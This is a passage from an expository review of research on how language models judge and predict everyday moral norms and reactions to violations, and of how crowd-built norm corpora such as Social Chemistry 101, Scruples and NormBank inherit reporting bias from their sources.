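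The order in which two violations are presented can change which one a model treats as worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two violations, using scenes from six levels of severity. They presented every pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the violations or whether its choices formed a consistent ranking. At one severity level, it moved physical harm in Grok's ranking from the worst of seven violations to the second least bad.

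When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Each ranking resembled most people's but matched none of that model's separate sets of choices. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent, and people are also sensitive to order. Still, averaging may make a model's judgments of severity look much more consistent than they are.

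### The reactions that models expect

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on expected reactions. Its dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday norm violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear. The researchers took them from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of situations with short written moral judgements, and kept only acts with negative judgements.

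In the study, 871 people each rated three scenarios. They chose what observers would do and what observers should do from eight options: do nothing, gossip, confront the violator verbally, confront the violator physically, inform an authority, stay away, praise, or celebrate. They also said how the violator and the observers would feel. The observers were family and close friends, weaker ties such as coworkers and acquaintances, or strangers.

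| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 22% | 35% |
| Coworkers and acquaintances | 38% | 12.5% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% |

People expected those closest to the violator to speak up and most strangers to leave the matter alone. They also expected a fair amount of gossip, but did not think observers ought to gossip.

Rai and colleagues gave the same questions to three closed models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three smaller open ones (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected inaction. The open models overpredicted gossip by up to 66% for weaker ties. When asked what observers should do, the models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

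The open models also predicted too much anger and disgust in observers, and the closed models predicted too much contempt. People thought that family and close friends would often feel some shame or guilt themselves, as a mother might over what her son did. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions people reported for these observers, but only 4% to 11% of those the models predicted.

The ratings of wrongness varied more between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the acts about as wrong as people did, the open models rated them as more wrong, and Claude rated them as significantly less wrong. So a model can overestimate punishment without overrating the wrongness of the acts. The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini roughly match the selection argument's prediction for clearly described acts, but other explanations also predict them.

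People expected sanctions to become gradually more likely as an observer's emotion grew stronger, but several models treated a sanction as almost certain even when the emotion was only moderately strong. Rai and colleagues found the same difference when they compared sanctions with how wrong an act seemed.

They also reduced the answers to whether an observer would impose any sanction at all. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision, the share of predicted sanctions that people also expected, with recall, the share of expected sanctions that the model predicted:

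F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1. For what observers would do, the models averaged 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for weaker ties and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere the paper gives lower averages, 0.69 for close ties and 0.56 for weaker ties. The matching averages for what observers should do are 0.62 and 0.46. The two sets of averages for what observers would do contradict each other, but both fall as the relationship grows more distant.

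Part of this fall may come from the measure, because F1 tends to be lower when sanctions are rarer. A program that always predicted a sanction would score 0.88 if people expected one in 78% of cases, but only 0.57 if they expected one in 40%. Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. In predicting strangers' emotional reactions, Llama scored about 0.80 and Claude about 0.76, but Llama predicted condemnation too often (recall 0.96, precision 0.69), while Claude missed more of it (recall 0.73, precision 0.80).

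Models also made few distinctions of degree in a game about fairness. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had people and four models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, watch one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up to 9 of the observer's own 10 points. People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as punishing required giving up more points. The models punished more often than people did. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then rose little as the split became more unequal. Text about unfair shares probably concerns differences much larger than two points, so selection could produce this pattern, but Liu and colleagues did not examine the models' training text.

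Models do not always predict punishment, however. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about a person who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The assaults ranged from a shove to a beating that broke bones, and the offenders from strangers to relatives of the witness. Each model's median rate of calling it right to report the crime was above 90%. The models predicted that people would actually report it much less often, especially when the crime was minor or the offender was close to the witness.

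The models can therefore predict leniency when loyalty gives people a reason for it. Reporting a brother to the police is also a much bigger step than gossiping about him, which may explain some of the difference from NormReact. The study did not compare the predictions with how often people report crimes, so the models may still overestimate or underestimate reporting.

### Other explanations for the harshness

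Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint, which would be a form of reporting bias. They also suggest that post-training rewards decisive answers, or that safety policies push models towards condemnation. They did not test any of these explanations. All six models had gone through post-training, so the results cannot show whether the harshness was there before post-training.

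The survey itself may have encouraged sanctions. Five of its eight options were sanctions and only one was to do nothing, so a model that chose at random would impose a sanction 62.5% of the time. People had the same options, but they may have been better at ignoring how many of them were sanctions. The questions about emotions may also have encouraged sanctions. Liu and colleagues found that asking about emotions in the fairness game increased punishment, and did so more in three of the four models than in people.

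Wording can also change a model's answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their verdict on a personal conflict in 11.6% of cases after a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" was added. Rai and colleagues used only one wording, but expected others to give similar results because the models' answers varied systematically with social distance.

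Some of the excess could also come from models always giving the most common answer, as in the examples of the lost wallet and the insult. If gossip were people's most common expectation for an acquaintance, such a model would predict it every time, even if most people expected something else. The models' answers in NormReact did vary less than people's. But people's most common expectation for strangers was inaction, so such models should have predicted it too often, and the models tested tended to predict it too rarely.

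The choice of scenarios may also have made the models harsher. Every act had already received a negative judgement, but participants considered only 73% of them morally wrong. A model that treated every scenario as a real offence, perhaps because most of the options were punishments, would predict too many sanctions. This could help explain the open models' high ratings of wrongness, but it fits GPT-5.2 and Gemini less well. The scenarios also came from Reddit, where somebody had thought them worth posting. NormReact therefore provides little evidence about the most minor wrongs, for which selection should distort expected reactions the most.

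The comparison uses people's answers rather than records of what observers really do, and Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If the participants did so, the models were even further from real life than the comparison suggests.

Testing models before and after post-training would help here, as it would with estimates of how common wrongdoing is. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) did this for a different problem, the gap between what a model judges to be wrong and what it chooses to do, and found that the gap existed in OLMo-3 before post-training. The comparison is rough because a pretrained model can only continue text and may respond differently from a chatbot to the same question. For NormReact, researchers would also have to check whether the accounts of minor wrongs in a model's corpus include more angry reactions than such wrongs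 draw in real life.

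## What a model assumes people do when nothing is said

If a woman says she left her bag with a stranger on a train while she fetched a coffee, her listeners assume that he did not go through it. They may assume this because most strangers leave bags alone, because strangers ought to, or both. A language model needs similar default assumptions, but reporting bias could distort them, since writers have far more reason to mention a bag that disappeared than one that was left alone.

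Most of the evidence suggests reporting bias does limited damage. Models' guesses about how people behave tend to lean towards the ideal, and models predict the average American rating of everyday behaviour very accurately. They are much worse at telling how these norms differ between countries. These results come mostly from direct questions, and few experiments test whether models use an unstated norm when nobody asks about it.

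### What people call normal

People's ideas of what is normal combine a descriptive norm with an injunctive one. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. For television, participants put the average at four hours but the normal amount at around three.

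For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as chance would produce. Bear and Knobe also fitted an equation to the logarithms of the answers:

log(normal) = 0.70 × log(average) + 0.33 × log(ideal) + a constant

Under this equation, doubling people's estimate of the average raises the normal amount by about 62%, while doubling their ideal raises it by about 26%.

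Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the study does not measure how often they differ in daily life. Adding the ideal to the predictions also raised the variance explained only from 93% to 96%. But the 93% was bound to be high because the quantities were on very different scales, from hours to calories, and any sensible answer about calories is in the thousands.

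This mixture could contribute to reporting bias. If people mention what they do not expect, and their expectations lean towards the ideal, an ordinary lie will seem worth mentioning even to someone who knows that people lie every week. Bear and Knobe cite an experiment by Egré and Cova with a similar implication. Participants who were told that half the children in a fire had died and half had survived agreed more readily that "many" had died than that "many" had survived. Neither study measured what people choose to write about, so the connection to reporting bias is a conjecture.

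### Samples that lean towards an ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, tested language models for the same tendency. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" so that no model could have read about it. They then gave GPT-4 the hours that 100 imaginary people spent on it, drawn at random around a mean of 45, with a grade from A+ to D- beside each number. They asked it either to state the average or to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours". They ran each version 100 times.

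| What earned the best grades | Average that GPT-4 stated | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Fewer hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours close to the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 stated the average almost exactly in every version, but its picks moved towards the better grades, especially when fewer hours were better. Telling the model not to favour the better grades did not remove the shift. In an earlier experiment by Bear and colleagues, 1,200 people saw graded amounts of an invented activity called "flubbing", and the first number that came to mind also moved towards the good grades.

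The wording of the request may explain part of GPT-4's shift, because a model that has just processed a hundred grades could read "pick" as asking for a good number rather than a typical one.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested 500 real concepts without any grades. For each one, a model answered separate questions about the average, the ideal and simply the amount, such as "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". They treated the last answer as a sample and measured how far it moved from the average:

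shift = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below, so a positive shift always means a move toward the ideal. GPT-4's shift was positive for 304 of the 444 concepts with usable answers (68%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Pretrained Llama models leaned the same way on 54% to 73% of the concepts. In all five pairs, the post-trained version did so more often, by 3 to 11 percentage points, so post-training seems to strengthen a tendency that begins in pretraining. One possible source is a reporting bias that makes conduct look better than it is. People often write down recommended amounts, such as eight hours of sleep, but seldom record how long they actually slept. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not examine any training text, and they leave open where the ideals come from.

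### Questions about lying and cheating

Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions that Bear and colleagues had asked people, including some about wrongdoing. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for all six questions below.

| Question | People: average | People: ideal | People: first number to come to mind | GPT-4: average | GPT-4: sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies a person tells in a week | 9.57 | 1.17 | 8.44 | 8.46 | 3.50 |
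| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 33.00 | 2.17 | 19.50 | 67.30 | 3.35 |
| People who drive drunk (%) | 11.30 | 1.23 | 9.45 | 1.38 | 2.60 |
| Dollars a person cheats on taxes | 437.45 | 82.00 | 350.32 | 508.00 | 2.88 |
| Times a person cheats on a partner in life | 1.52 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 15.29 |
| Middle-school students who suffer bullying (%) | 17.59 | 0.81 | 19.46 | 27.57 | 3.35 |

People's first answers were usually a little more optimistic than their estimates of the average. For exam cheating, the first answer went 44% of the way from the estimated average to the ideal, but for lies it went only 13%. For infidelity and bullying, it was slightly worse than the estimated average. So people's default assumptions about wrongdoing are fairly close to what they think actually happens. The figures do not show whether people or GPT-4 were right, because the comparison includes no true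 rates.

GPT-4's samples are much harder to interpret, because it seems to have returned a small number almost regardless of the question. Of the 36 samples in this comparison, 32 fell between 2 and 6. GPT-4's sample for the calories a person eats in a day was 3.7, although it put the average at 2,400. When the ideal is zero and the average is well above three, such a small number automatically counts as a lean towards the ideal.

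Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the shifts of people and GPT-4 across these questions and found a correlation of −0.02. They concluded that the model's values do not match people's, but answers unrelated to the question would also produce a correlation near zero. If GPT-4 gave such answers to some of the 500 questions, part of its 68% is an artefact too. The glubbing experiment does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that models' samples lean towards an ideal.

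### Predicting what people find appropriate

The strongest evidence against the worry about missing norms comes from tests of manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. The American participants, also 555 in number, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each model estimated the average American rating five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

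GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings and came closer to them than any participant's ratings did. GPT-5 explained 91% and Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in between. Participants could give only whole numbers, so Strimling and colleagues also rounded the models' estimates.

| Model | Mean error | Mean error after rounding | Participants it outperformed | Participants it outperformed after rounding |
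|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained the most variance but had a larger mean error than GPT-4.5. This is possible because explained variance, like a correlation, is unaffected by a consistent offset. Some of the error also comes from the survey, whose averages had a typical standard error of about 0.3 points.

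Hardly anyone writes that it is fine to hold hands in a park or odd to do a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview. The models did not do badly on such combinations, which suggests that they can learn norms that writers do not state outright. They may have learned these norms from indirect traces, such as complaints and excuses, although the study cannot show this.

The scenarios are mild, however. They include fighting, cursing and spitting, but no theft, lying or betrayal. The ratings also measure an injunctive norm, so the study does not test whether models know how often passengers argue on buses.

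### The errors that models share

The models made some large errors. The table shows the average human rating and each model's estimate for five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
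| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |

Most of the models seem to have misread the phrase "reading in church". Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models took it to mean private reading during a service, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. GPT-5's estimate supports this because it was too high, as one would expect if the model had taken the phrase to mean devotional reading. Reporting bias may still help explain why the other models chose the wrong meaning, since writers rarely mention that a congregation read a psalm but are more likely to mention someone reading a thriller during the service. It could also explain the low estimates for reading in class, because writers mention a pupil's book mainly when it is the wrong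 one.

Kissing at the movies is the best candidate for reporting bias. All four models rated it 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show couples kissing in cinemas but seldom show the annoyance of the people behind them. This selection would make a minor offence look harmless, the opposite of its effect on murder. But the gap might also arise because the models' estimates reflect a quick kiss, while participants imagined a long one.

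For mumbling at the movies, the models' estimates probably follow the usual tone of the word "mumble", which is negative even though speaking quietly in a cinema is considerate. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that people only write about mumblers who irritate them. Rewording the scenarios would help settle these cases. If a model's estimate for "reading a hymn book in church" matched people's ratings, the original error would have come from the phrasing, not from something false the model had learned about churchgoers.

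Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Some of this agreement would appear even if the models erred independently, because the researchers compared all of them with the same slightly inaccurate survey averages. Most of it must have another cause, such as similar training text or similar interpretations of ambiguous phrases.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

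Participants gave their own view, while the models predicted the average, which favours the models wherever people disagree. Suppose half of all participants rate a scenario 2 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 4.5, so every participant is 2.5 points away from it, even if they all know that opinion is split. A model that answers 4.5 makes no error. The share of participants that a model outperforms therefore partly measures how much people disagree with one another.

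Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report what society accepts, not their personal taste, so each participant was also estimating a shared norm. That seems plausible for singing in a lift, but less so for praying aloud on a bus, because religious and secular people may simply disagree about it.

In a later paper by the same team, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people and six models estimated the average ratings for the same scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so their advantage does not come only from the difference in tasks. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when they were supposed to estimate an average.

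People's mistakes differed, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked better than using either alone, which means people collectively know something about American manners that the models' estimates don't reflect.

### Norms that are obvious only locally

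American manners are an easy case for models that learn from a great deal of English text. A norm that everyone in one country takes for granted and few people elsewhere describe in English should be much harder to learn. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5 and three later models on 90 societies. The human ratings came from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people about 15 behaviours, each in 10 situations.

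The models underestimated the differences between societies, which were only 43% to 49% as large in their estimates as in the survey. Their estimates also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about a particular act, with correlations averaging 0.23 to 0.33.

The models' performance varied by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviours that people object to as vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differ over each scenario. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss differences over vulgar behaviour more openly in text. This would fit reporting bias well, since travel writers will probably warn visitors about kissing in public but are less likely to explain when people there chat and when they keep quiet. However,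 nobody counted how often texts mention these norms, and the survey covers only 15 behaviours.

Asking questions in the local language helped only modestly, though it should have helped more if the norms were missing only from English text. In a test with 16 societies, it recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model. In a separate test with four societies and four languages, the added variation improved the match with the survey for only two of the four models. No model recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. The models may not have learned these norms in any language, or they may have learned them but not reflect them in their estimates. The survey is also imperfect, since about 70% of the participants were students and the samples were not nationally representative.

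Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. This comes close to measuring a default expectation, because the model has to fill in the missing country. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. When the 90 societies were ranked by how closely their survey answers matched each model's ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. Someone in Lima who asks whether a remark was rude, without saying where she lives, may therefore get an answer that fits neither Peru nor the United States.

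### Stating a norm and relying on it

A model that rates reading other people's letters as wrong can state the norm. It relies on the norm if, when asked to find the landlord's phone number among a flatmate's papers, it leaves the sealed envelopes alone without a reminder. Relying on the norm is harder because the request does not mention privacy, so the model also has to infer that the norm applies. Small details can change the answer. For instance, opening an envelope is fine if it is addressed to the person asking. The norm corpus NormBank records contexts that reverse a judgment.

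*Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) describes one of the few experiments on using unstated norms. It tests whether models can work out which object a speaker means when the answer depends on a social norm. For instance, if a dinner guest asks for a glass, and one is clean and the other has lipstick on the rim, the guest means the clean one. The test covers everyday tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving, and even the strongest models struggled to handle its norms consistently. By contrast, models' predictions of American manners were excellent, but the norms were different as well as the task, so the gap does not prove that the same model knew a norm and failed to apply it.

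A medical test by Sivaprasad and colleagues comes closer because it compares a model's decisions with its own statements. GPT-4 played a doctor and set a recovery time for each of 35 lists of symptoms, then gave the average and the ideal recovery time for each list. In 26 of the 35 cases, the time it set was on the ideal side of the average it gave, and for most lists the ideal was shorter than the average. A hospital that relied on such decisions might send patients home too early, even though the model could give a longer average when asked. The test concerns illness, not morality, and includes no real recovery times.

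The same split appears when models simulate a population. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models can describe how a group's answers are distributed, but that their own repeated answers do not follow that distribution. It traces the mismatch to the models' word probabilities and links it to post-training on instructions. This may help explain why simulated players in economic games often differ less from one another than people do.

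Reminding a model to be realistic may not be enough. Shapira and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, and in one version they told the models to predict what a human would do. The pretrained models still predicted people's bargaining and haggling better than the post-trained models in 105 of 108 comparisons. When the researchers told the models to take the part of a selfish person, the pretrained models still did better in 100 of 106.

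None of these experiments tests whether a model relies on a moral norm that it has just stated correctly. Researchers could test this by pairing each of the 555 scenarios with a task in which the norm matters but nobody mentions it. For example, they could ask a model to schedule a phone call on a Sunday when the user's calendar shows a church service from ten to eleven. If the model rates talking on the phone in church as highly inappropriate but books the call for half past ten, it can state the norm but does not rely on it.

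## Norm corpora and the bias they inherit

When hardly anyone writes down the rules of ordinary decency, researchers can pay people to do it. A norm corpus is the resulting dataset, in which people state or rate norms that usually go unstated. Several groups built such corpora between 2019 and 2023, and Delphi, a system that makes moral judgments, was trained on a combination of some of them.

Paying workers gives them a reason to state the obvious, but they still need prompts. Most prompts come from sources where people describe problems, so the selection that keeps ordinary conduct out of text also affects which rules the workers think of. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by having people write about good and bad conduct in pairs, by using children's comics, or by starting from a behaviour instead of a story.

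### Rules of thumb for a five-year-old

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects 104,000 one-sentence situations and 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about them. Each rule combines a judgment with an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

The workers who wrote the rules were told to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. Adults do state obvious things to children, so this instruction gets round the maxim of quantity. For example, the situation "Punching someone" leads to the rule "It is unacceptable to injure a person", which also covers pushing people down the stairs. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and apply beyond it. For a customer who did not tip a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, and a rule that mentioned last Tuesday was too specific. A good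 rule was that it is usually fine not to tip cashiers in shops.

Workers then labelled the rules for 12 attributes. The paper lists four rules for the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me": people should not injure others, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. The table's labels for the rule about stealing are illustrative but follow the published definitions.

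| Attribute | Label for "People should not steal from others" |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Morality (not etiquette, advice or a plain fact) |
| Area of moral concern | Fairness and cheating |
| Who should follow it | The friend |
| Whether the friend does the act | Yes, explicitly |
| Whether people control the act | Yes |
| How good or bad the act is | Very bad, the lowest of five levels |
| How many people would agree | Over 90% |
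| Legality | Illegal |
| Cultural pressure | Strong pressure against |

No attribute records how often people steal, and the label for whether the friend steals applies only to this story. The middle level of the scale from very bad to very good, "Expected / OK", groups things that nearly everyone does, such as wearing clothes, with things that people merely allow.

Forbes and colleagues call their rules descriptive, meaning that the rules describe people's judgments, not what is truly right. The term can mislead because psychologists would call most of these rules injunctive norms. The rules also reflect what is obvious to a particular group. Of the 137 workers, 89% were white, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States.

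### What the prompts leave out

The situations came from four sources.

| Source | Situations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal confessions | 32,000 | "My girlfriend cheated and im cheating back on her" |
| r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong | 30,000 | "banning my ex from my Spotify account" |
| ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories | 30,000 | "Clark Ryder was proud of his job as a photojournalist." |
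| Dear Abby, an advice column | 12,000 | "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home" |

About 71% of the situations come from the two forums and the advice column, where people mostly write about problems. The story sentences partly balance this. For example, one sentence about an unsure man asking his friends led to the rule that it is okay to ask friends about something you need to know. However, Forbes and colleagues chose sentences that were likely to mention two people, and even everyday stories describe something happening.

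Prompts about trouble are partly useful here, because a breach draws attention to the rule it breaks, as the punch did. The corpus is more likely to miss norms about acts that nobody confesses to or asks about. A worker who reads about an ex's Spotify account has no reason to write that people may drink from a public fountain, or that they must not poison it. Some grave wrongs are missing too, because the researchers filtered out the most disturbing confessions by keyword and let workers skip situations involving torture or abuse. The corpus therefore probably covers moderate misconduct best.

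The prompts also affect whether a rule is phrased as praise or blame. Workers were not supposed to state the same idea twice, so someone who had written that it is irresponsible to avoid chores could not add that it is responsible to do them. A situation about never taking out the trash is more likely to lead to the first version. Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, used the r/AmITheAsshole situations to predict the verdicts of individual forum members. They found that many situations had few rules, and that most of those situations had rules supporting only one side. To supply the other side, they reversed judgments, for example by changing "It is okay" to "It is not okay". NormReact, the test of expected reactions, narrowed the selection further by keeping only acts with negative judgments.

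A model seems to learn little from 292,000 rules alone. Forbes and colleagues trained models to write rules for new situations, and people rated the relevance of the results from 1 to 3. GPT-2 XL scored 2.53 after both pretraining and training on the corpus, but only 1.37 without pretraining, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. Part of the gap must arise because the model without pretraining also had to learn English from the corpus. But a pretrained model that had not been trained on the corpus produced nothing like a rule of thumb. Most likely, the model learned most of what it knew from ordinary text and learned from the norm corpus how to state it.

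### Verdicts from a forum

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) chose the source for *Scruples* with reporting bias in mind. Citing Gordon and Van Durme, they argued that fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people encounter. They collected 32,766 real anecdotes from r/AmITheAsshole, along with 626,714 votes by forum members on who was in the wrong. In one anecdote, the poster shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven votes went against the salesman.

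| Who was in the wrong | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| The other person | 54.4% |
| The author | 29.8% |
| Nobody | 8.9% |
| Everybody | 4.8% |
| Not enough information | 2.1% |

In the part of Lourie and colleagues' corpus set aside for developing models, 89% of the votes held that somebody had done wrong. Using real anecdotes instead of fiction replaced one reporting bias with another, because people post on this forum only when they suspect that somebody behaved badly. A model that applied the 89% rate to everyday life would predict wrongdoing in nearly every encounter with a neighbour or a salesman.

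The votes also favour the posters, perhaps because voters hear only their side. About 65% of votes cleared the poster, excluding votes for more information. Lee and Goldwasser found almost the same share in 66,603 verdicts by 30 of the forum's most active members.

Scruples keeps the split of opinion, which most norm corpora discard. This raises a technical problem, because a model that gives the author a 50% chance of being blamed may be sure that opinion is evenly divided or may have no idea. Lourie and colleagues separated the two by having the model produce a positive number α for each verdict:

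expected share of votes for a verdict = its α ÷ the sum of all the αs

With two possible verdicts, αs of 50 and 50 give each verdict an expected share of 50%, as do αs of 1 and 1. But the true split is probably close to even when both αs are 50, whereas all splits are equally likely when both are 1.

The corpus also includes 10,000 randomly matched pairs of actions. Workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, somebody asked a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library, and somebody else put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the library request as less ethical. Such comparisons can rank acts by severity, but workers have to choose one act as worse even if both are harmless.

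### Good and bad conduct in pairs

Researchers can also correct the imbalance by having people write about both wrong and acceptable behavior. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. For the short everyday scenarios, workers wrote one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. The virtue examples come in pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, a customer who gets too much change either knowingly leaves with it or returns it at once. Returning the change therefore appears as often as keeping it, even though people rarely write about it.

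Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed, and took longer ones from Reddit only if at least 100 people had voted and 95% of them agreed. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples with the same categories, also excludes split judgments. A model trained on such data learns clear cases well but has few examples from which to learn to recognise when people disagree.

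In paired writing, workers can also give away the answer in their choice of words. A simple program that ignored word order classified 62.9% of the everyday scenarios correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder set, filtered to remove such clues, it got 44.0%, and a version of BERT fell from 86.5% to 48.7%. This kind of filtering removes examples that are easy for models, so their scores were bound to drop. Still, some of what looked like moral knowledge in these early models was probably sensitivity to wording.

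*Moral Stories* (2020) is a corpus of 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each story gives a norm, a situation, a person's intention, a moral action with its consequence, and an immoral action with its consequence. Both actions must allow the person to achieve the intention. If the norm is about leaving tips, for instance, the intention might be to pay for a meal, which the diner can do with or without a tip.

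Each story therefore describes ordinary good conduct in its setting, which most text lacks. But the norms come from Social Chemistry 101, so the stories inherit any gaps in its topics. The writers also had to think of a situation they would be likely "to encounter or hear about" in daily life, and the diary study by Hofmann and colleagues found that people hear about bad conduct more often than good.

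### Lessons from a children's comic

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, pointed out that most stories are hard to learn norms from because writers often assume readers already know them. They therefore used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that the American children's magazine *Highlights* has published since the 1940s, about two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, labelled them by character and replaced the names with pronouns.

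After training on half of the sentences, BERT labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly, while 20 people managed 81.8%. BERT may have learned the style of the comic as well as the norms, since it is unlikely to have understood children's manners better than adults did. The researchers may also have lowered the people's score by asking them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, because bad behaviour, such as a boy not sharing his toys, can be unsurprising.

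The researchers then tried the trained model on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, and it labelled 74.1% correctly. The published scores imply that about 74% of the plot ideas had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done just as well. The model's other scores, however, show that it had learned something useful.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, argue that comics written to teach children are a safer source than Reddit, which may contain biased or unsuitable examples. They also had workers label the strips with the values involved, from a list of 27. The workers agreed only moderately, often because one act involved several values. The comic's main limitation is its size, since one strip a month gives fewer than 1,000 in two decades. The topics are presumably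 lessons that parents think children still need, so the strips would cover sharing and table manners far better than the rule against poisoning people.

### Starting from the behaviour

In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual order by giving workers a setting and a behaviour and asking when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, might be unexpected from the dentist or a patient who is checking in, but not from a patient who is rinsing. The corpus contains 155,000 norms with an average of 2.6 conditions each, such as a person's role or age, the time of day, or what else the person is doing.

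This design suits acts that are fine in one context and forbidden in another. A customer may drink coffee in a café, but a barista at work may not. Workers had to think of contexts for each label, including the ordinary, acceptable case that nobody would post about.

The behaviours, however, came from GPT-3. The researchers prompted it to list roles for each setting and then behaviours for each role. They also asked for unexpected behaviours, which adds acts that a list of typical behaviour would miss but makes the collection less like an ordinary day. The corpus's coverage therefore depends on what GPT-3 learned from text about what goes on in a bank or a hospital, rather than on complaints on forums. Some of the settings also came from labels for scenes in films.

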